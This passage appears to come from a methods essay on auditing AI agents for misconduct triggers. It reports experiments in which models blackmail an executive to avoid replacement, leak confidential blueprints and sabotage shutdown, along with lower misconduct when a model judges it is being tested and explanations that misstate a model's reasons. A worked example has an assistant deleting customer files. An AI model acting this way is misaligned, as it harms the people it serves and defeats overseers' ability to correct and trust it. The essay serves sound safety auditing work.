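Alignment audits often start from a constructed scenario. The auditor controls every email and instruction in it, so there is no old run to restore, and the scenario's details can serve as units.

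Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* placed 16 models in a fictional company as an agent that handles email. In one scenario, the agent learns that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair, which gives it a chance to blackmail him. In another, a supposed competitor asks for confidential blueprints. Anthropic varied whether the agent faced replacement and whether its goal, usually to serve American interests, conflicted with the company's new direction. These are results for five of the models, from 100 samples per condition:

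| Model | Blackmail: threat and goal conflict | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |

With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, the only misconduct was one leak in 100 samples from Llama 4 Maverick. At a threshold of 50%, blackmail required the goal conflict for GPT-4.1 but not for Claude Opus 4, so the minimal trigger depends on the model.

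Anthropic kept the rest of the scenario, including the affair and hints that no one else could stop the replacement. In the versions without a threat, emails state clearly that the agent will not be replaced. This is a contrastive replacement rather than a deletion, and the reassurance may itself suppress the behaviour.

Anthropic also varied the wording of the instructions. Across eight different goals, Claude Opus 4's rate of leaking blueprints ranged from 2% to 84%. Direct instructions not to misuse personal affairs or disclose secrets lowered the rate of blackmail from 96% to 37% and the rate of leaking from 96% to 75%. *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, by thezvi, relays an informal test that tied the self-preservation to a single line of the system prompt, which is a good reason to search the prompt line by line.

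Researchers have also varied the instructions in a shutdown scenario from Palisade Research. A model works through maths problems and learns that asking for the next one will shut it down. In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade reported that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment for *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* and ran 1,000 episodes of each version with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as non-compliant if the model did anything other than immediately ask for the next problem, even if it only saved its answers first.

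| Version | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task | 7% |
| Also told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Also told that this takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Also told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

The team concluded that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive does. One commenter on the post objected that a model might see the advantage of avoiding shutdown and still obey an explicit order. The objection is partly persuasive, because the order may only suppress the resistance. The last version is better evidence because it removes the conflict between finishing the task and shutting down. It supports the narrower conclusion that Gemini resisted to finish its task, which the commenter would accept.

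Clear instructions didn't always work. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, a stricter instruction raised Grok 4's resistance from 93% to 97%.

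The most systematic of these studies is *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute. It varied 12 factors independently in 11 environments, with 23 models and over 600,000 samples. Six factors were strategic, such as a threat to the AI, and six were not, such as the date or the amount of irrelevant content. A logistic regression estimated each factor's separate effect on the odds of misconduct. The two groups of factors explained the behaviour about equally well. Stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions to avoid misconduct and instructions about acting independently had the largest effects. Because the regression adds up separate effects, it can't identify two details that affect behaviour only in combination.

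Järviniemi and colleagues also describe a problem they call circular analysis. Researchers often adjust a scenario until a model misbehaves, and almost any later change may then lower the rate of misbehaviour, because the scenario was tuned to work exactly as it stood. Anthropic developed its scenarios this way on two Claude models, so part of the drop after removing a threat could come from disturbing a tuned prompt. Removing an unrelated email of similar length instead would be a useful placebo.

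None of these audits searched for a minimal set. They compared variants written by hand, which Järviniemi and colleagues combined at random. A search would have been feasible. If four of a scenario's 30 emails and instructions matter, prefix search takes at most 25 tests, or roughly 110 queries at the earlier example's rates of 80% and 5%. For comparison, Anthropic used 100 samples for one condition with one model. Threats and reassurances can cancel out, so the auditor would need to finish by removing each remaining unit in turn.

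Newer models may misbehave too rarely in these scenarios for a trigger search to be useful. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models on blackmail, espionage and murder scenarios under five sets of instructions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in at most 1% of runs in every condition, even when told that no human would review their actions.

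### When a shorter scenario looks more like a test

A low rate can also mean that the model recognised the test. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It blackmailed in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% when it stated that it was in an evaluation. Anthropic didn't control what the model concluded, and stated reasoning may not reflect what drives a decision, so the gap doesn't prove that suspecting a test prevents blackmail.

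If it does, removing harmless details could mislead a search. Suppose Claude says the situation is real in half of its runs with a full inbox, but in only a tenth once the ordinary emails are removed. If Claude always says whether the situation is real, and the blackmail rate for each answer stays the same, the overall rate falls from about 31% to 11%. A search with a threshold of 20% would then keep some ordinary emails as part of the trigger, although they only made the scenario more believable.

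Shortening can also raise the rate. Anthropic notes that its prompts put the important facts close together, which may have encouraged models to use them all. Removing the ordinary emails makes the affair and the replacement stand out even more. In the shutdown scenario, suspicion seems to go along with more resistance. Gemini wondered whether the shutdown notice was part of the real challenge in 33% of its non-compliant episodes. After the advance warning there were fewer failures, and it wondered this in 89% of them.

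Replacing emails with ordinary ones, instead of deleting them, keeps the length and setting much the same. The auditor can also record how often the model mentions being tested during the search, and re-examine any cut that changes this. *AutoHoney* makes the setting more realistic by placing opportunities for misconduct in production codebases. For a trigger found in an artificial inbox, the most useful check is to put it into several new inboxes full of ordinary mail and measure again how often the behaviour occurs.

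## Running and reporting an audit under a fixed query budget

Suppose the handbook has grown to 200 passages. The assistant that reads it deletes customer files on about 80% of calls, and the auditor may send 600 queries to find out why. The auditor suspects that at most five passages are responsible, but doesn't know how they combine. The units are passages, the removal method is deletion, and the judge is a rule that checks whether the assistant called the deletion tool on a customer file.

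One reasonable way to divide the queries is this:

| Stage | Queries | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the behaviour | 40 | 20 on the full handbook, 20 with no passages |
| Rank the passages | 100 | Each query leaves out 30 passages |
| Exact search | 180 | About 40 tests at 4.5 queries each |
| Final checks | 220 | Fresh queries on the result |
| Reserve | 60 | A failed shortlist or a second trigger |

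The figure of 4.5 is the average for the sequential test at rates of 80% and 5%. The final checks get the largest share because they need fresh queries.

### From 200 passages to three

Suppose the assistant deletes files in 17 of the 20 calls with the full handbook and in none of the 20 without it. The background rate is then probably below 14%. The auditor sets the threshold at 40%, roughly halfway between the two observed rates.

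For the ranking, the auditor plans 100 queries so that each passage is missing from exactly 15 of them, then counts how many of those 15 still led to a deletion. If five passages are all needed, each of them has an average count below 1, because the behaviour drops to the background rate without it, while a harmless passage has an average count of about 6.

A cutoff of two keeps each needed passage about 96% of the time and also keeps six or seven of the 195 harmless ones, so the shortlist has about a dozen passages. The chance that it lacks at least one of the five needed passages is one in six, so the auditor should test the shortlisted passages together and add the next ones in the ranking if they don't trigger the behaviour.

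Only three passages matter in this audit, which makes the ranking sharper. Suppose passages 31, 88, 112 and 154 make the cutoff. Together they produce the deletion, and removing 31, 88 or 154 on its own stops it, but removing 112 doesn't. These five tests take about 22 queries. Passage 31 defines "spring cleaning" as deleting the files of closed accounts, passage 88 says that an account counts as closed after a year without orders, and passage 154 asks the reader to do the spring cleaning first.

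If no passage had met the cutoff, the handbook would probably contain a spare trigger, because the behaviour then survives most removals. The auditor would fall back on prefix search over the whole handbook, which takes at most 48 tests, or about 216 queries. The search allocation and the reserve together can cover this.

Sending each passage alone would also have given a ranking, but a poor one here. It would have used a third of the budget, could not have detected a trigger that needs three passages together, and at a 5% background rate would have made about ten harmless passages appear to trigger the behaviour.

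### Final checks

The auditor now has a candidate trigger of three passages and runs six checks, in this order.

| Check | Queries | Deletions | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query the trigger again, alternating with the full handbook | 60 | 24 of 30 and 25 of 30 | If only the trigger's rate is low, the search kept a lucky subset. If both are low, the model or its settings have changed. |
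| 2. Remove each unit from the trigger once more | 30 | 0, 1 and 0 of 10 | The trigger contains a unit it doesn't need. Drop it and repeat the check. |
| 3. Remove the trigger from the full handbook | 20 | 1 of 20 | The rest of the handbook contains another trigger. |
| 4. Remove random sets of three other passages | 20 | 16 of 20 | The behaviour is fragile, and almost any cut stops it. Check 3 is then weak evidence. |
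| 5. Put the trigger in new contexts, and query the same contexts without it | 40 | 13 of 20 and 0 of 20 | If the rate is low with the trigger, the new text suppresses it. If it is high without the trigger, the new text has its own trigger or the judge is too lenient. |
| 6. Search again in a different order | About 160 | Same three passages | A different result is a second trigger, and a repair has to deal with both. |

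In check 2, the auditor counts a unit as needed if at most three of the ten queries produce a deletion. If the deletion rate is 80% for an unneeded unit and 5% for a needed one, this rule misclassifies each kind about once in 1,000 times. Checks 4 and 5 use a new random set or a new context for every query, because twenty repeats of one set would measure that set precisely but wouldn't show whether other sets behave the same way.

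Check 5's result is lower than check 1's, but not by enough to mean much. With 13 deletions in 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 85%.

As a shortcut, the auditor can start check 6 by removing each of the three passages from the full handbook, one at a time, which takes about 14 queries. If the behaviour is monotone and stops after each removal, each passage is a removal set by itself. Every trigger then contains all three passages, so there is no other minimal trigger.

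The shortcut depends on monotonicity, so the auditor uses some of the leftover search allocation for a prefix search that starts from the last passage. For a trigger of three passages, this takes at most 32 tests, or about 144 queries. An auditor without enough queries left can follow Zeller, who expected programmers to fix the first cause, rerun the original test and look for another cause only if the failure persisted.

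Three passages are also few enough to test every smaller subset. Check 2 has already covered the pairs, so only the single passages remain, and testing them takes another 14 queries. The audit has then used about 505 of its 600 queries.

Automated audits of about this size already exist. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a language model looked for odd behaviour in other models and investigated it by editing the prompts. Each investigation tried 5 to 15 edits with 30 responses per edit, or 150 to 450 queries, and cost one or two dollars. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma misstated the range in one of 30.

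Deleting units would probably not have led to that explanation, because the names mattered for what they suggested. But an investigator that tests its own guesses can't promise a minimal result. Karvonen and colleagues also ran into the problem that check 4 is meant to catch. Some outputs, such as the name of a story's main character, changed after almost any small edit, and the team removed such cases from its evaluation data.

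### With 100 queries or 5,000

| Stage | 100 queries | 600 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the behaviour | 20 | 40 | 200 |
| Rank the passages | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| Exact search | 18 | 180 | 1,100 |
| Final checks | 12 | 220 | 1,750 |
| Reserve | 0 | 60 | 1,000 |

With 100 queries, the outcome depends heavily on the size of the trigger. The auditor can use 50 queries for the ranking, leave out 40 passages each time, and keep passages with a count of at most one. If the trigger consists of two passages, both are kept about 84% of the time, along with roughly one harmless passage. The auditor can then find the pair with four tests and use the last 12 queries for a rough estimate of its rate. This leaves no queries for controls, new contexts or other triggers, which the auditor should state in the report.

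If five passages are needed, there is only a 64% chance that all five make the cutoff, and about 29 harmless ones make it too. The auditor can check whether this shortlist of about 34 produces the behaviour, but doesn't have enough queries left to shrink it. The shortlist isn't a minimal trigger, but it is still useful to someone willing to read 34 passages out of 200.

With 5,000 queries, the auditor can run a full sequential test on each passage alone, which takes about 940 queries and finds the passages that trigger the behaviour by themselves. Another 1,100 queries allow about five prefix searches in different orders. The final checks can include 100 new contexts, each with five queries that include the trigger and five that don't. These are probably better uses of the queries than estimating one trigger's rate more precisely. ProxySPEX would also fit the budget, but it would use at least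 3,100 queries for 200 passages.

A larger budget also makes rarer behaviours traceable. At a rate of 30%, a test needs about 60 queries, so a prefix search of 48 tests takes up to 2,880 queries. A budget of 600 would run out after ten tests.

### Choosing a method

For a trigger of five among 200 passages, the methods differ enormously in cost once the auditor multiplies the tests by the repeats.

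| Method | Tests | Queries at 4.5 per test |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix search | About 40, at most 48 | About 180, at most 216 |
| Deleting smaller and smaller blocks, if the behaviour is monotone | At most about 70 | About 315 |
| Leave-one-out | 200 | 900 |
| ddmin's formal worst case | 40,600 | 182,700 |

The figures for prefix search and block deletion come from formulas in *Analysis of Lithium's algorithm* (Wang, 2013). Lithium is a program reducer that works much like ddmin but tests only complements. Wang estimates that prefix search takes about M log₂ N tests to find a trigger of M units among N, which is 38 tests here. The limit of 48 allows for rounding and a final round. Block deletion takes far fewer tests when the needed units are adjacent, because the number of tests then grows only with log₂ N + M.

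The next table accounts for the structure of the behaviour, the noise, and whether the auditor can send queries in parallel, as well as the number of tests.

| Method | Units | Trigger size | Structure | Noisy outputs | Parallel | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit alone | Any number, if short | One | OR | Retest every yes | Yes | A minimum trigger, if one unit works |
| Leave-one-out | Up to about 30 | Any | AND | Repeat each test | Yes | The whole trigger, if it is a plain AND |
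| Random removals, as in the worked audit | Hundreds | Up to about five | AND | Tolerates them | Yes | None, only a ranking |
| Binary splitting | Hundreds | Small share of the units | AND or OR | Repeat each test | No | The exact set, if the structure is right |
| Prefix search | Hundreds or more | Up to about ten | Any monotone | Repeat each test | No | Subset-minimal |
| QuickXplain | Hundreds or more | Several units close together | Any monotone | Repeat each test | No | Subset-minimal |
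| ddmin, complements only | Up to a few hundred | Unknown or large | Any | Repeat, and recheck accepted cuts | Partly | 1-minimal |
| ContextCite or CAMAB | Dozens to about 100 | Few | Roughly additive | Need log-probabilities | ContextCite only | None |
| ProxySPEX | Up to about 1,000 | Up to about five | Mixed | Tolerates them | Yes | None |

All the guarantees assume that every test gives the right answer. For most audits with a small trigger, a ranking followed by prefix search or single removals is a good default. ddmin is safer when the auditor expects suppression. If each query takes minutes and parallel calls are unlimited, random removals may be the only practical way to start.

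### Why the model's own account is no substitute

Asking the assistant why it deleted the files takes one query instead of 500, but models are poor at finding the smallest input change that would alter their own decisions, even when the input is very simple.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested this with seven models, including GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, or whether a patient had heart disease. Each input had two to four features, and each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every input and work out the smallest edit that would reverse any given prediction. They then asked the model to make such an edit and checked the result in a fresh conversation.

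When asked only for an edit that would change the prediction, the models usually produced one, but it changed far more than necessary. o3 succeeded every time, and its edits overshot the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16%, 42% and 50% of the full range of the data in the three tasks. To push a house over the price limit, it often chose the largest house available, with the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Across all models and tasks, only 2.89% of the edits were minimal.

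When the researchers asked for the smallest possible edit, the models changed the input too little. On the income task, the share of edits that worked fell from 97.14% to 36.30%. On average, 14.9% of edits were exactly minimal, and no model got above 32% on any task. In a separate test, o3 correctly picked the closest of four inputs in all 1,000 trials, so difficulty measuring the size of an edit doesn't explain these results. Telling DeepSeek-R1 70B to predict its own answers before choosing an edit raised its success rate only from 21.44% to 23.34%.

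An auditor would make the equivalent errors by padding a list with passages that don't matter, or by giving a short list that lacks one that does. The study used models that are now old, and it tested which changes would reverse a decision, which is closer to finding a removal set than a trigger. But searching a handbook with 200 passages is much harder than searching a table with four columns.

Later results are somewhat more encouraging. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, gave ten open models a similar task with film reviews and short texts. Each doubling in model size raised the share of edits that worked by about 12 percentage points. The researchers measured how close the edits were to the original text, but couldn't compare them with the true minimum. Asking a model to name its reasons first made the edits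 smaller and more sensible to people but less likely to change the model's prediction, so the fact that an explanation is convincing isn't evidence that it is correct.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a model's explanation helps others predict its behaviour on similar inputs. For 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the explanations removed 11–37% of the prediction errors. But 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the men and women were exchanged.

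They also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those of stronger outside models, which suggests some self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained two small models to predict both their own behaviour and each other's. Either way, the explanations leave out a lot. In about 58% of responses in the advisor task of Pawar and colleagues, a fact the model hadn't cited had more measured influence than one it had cited.

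It is sensible to use the model's explanation to rank parts of the input for prefix search, where a wrong explanation adds only a few tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so it is best to ask in a separate query. Repeated requests can also produce different explanations.

### What the report should contain

A reported trigger is hard to interpret without the test used to find it. In one of Zeller's cases, 10,000 random characters crashed the Unix typesetting program TROFF. The ddmin algorithm reduced them to three characters when any crash counted, and to 393 when the crash had to happen at the same place in the program. For agents, the result depends just as much on the exact question. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives an example of a single tool call for which the answer to one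 question is the policy behind the choice of tool, and the answer to another is the source of a reservation number.

For the handbook audit, the report could contain these entries:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and judge | A call to the deletion tool on a customer file, detected by a rule, with the number of outputs a person checked |
| Units | 200 passages, with the question, instructions and tools kept fixed |
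| Removal method | Deletion, with the remaining passages in their original order |
| Model and settings | Exact version, dates, and the application's own sampling settings |
| Repeats | Sequential tests averaging 4.5 queries, then 10 to 30 fresh queries per subset |
| Queries spent | About 505 of 600, listed by stage |
| Trigger and rates | Passages 31, 88 and 154: 24 of 30 alone, 25 of 30 with the full handbook, 0 of 20 with no passages |
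| Kind of minimality | Subset-minimal at a threshold of 40%, with every smaller subset tested. Also the minimum trigger if the behaviour is monotone |
| Other triggers | None found by single removals from the full handbook or by one search in reverse order |

The report should also include unclear results, even though some studies exclude them. When Karvonen and colleagues built their test questions, they counted an edit as having an effect if it moved the behaviour's rate by at least 50 percentage points and as having none if it moved the rate by at most 15, and they left out edits that fell in between. Zhou, Sang and colleagues likewise didn't score a suggestion if the model gave the suggested answer in exactly two of four attempts without it. In an audit, if removing a passage lowers the behaviour's rate from 80% to 50%, the passage contributes to the behaviour but isn't needed to meet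 the chosen threshold, and the report should give both rates.
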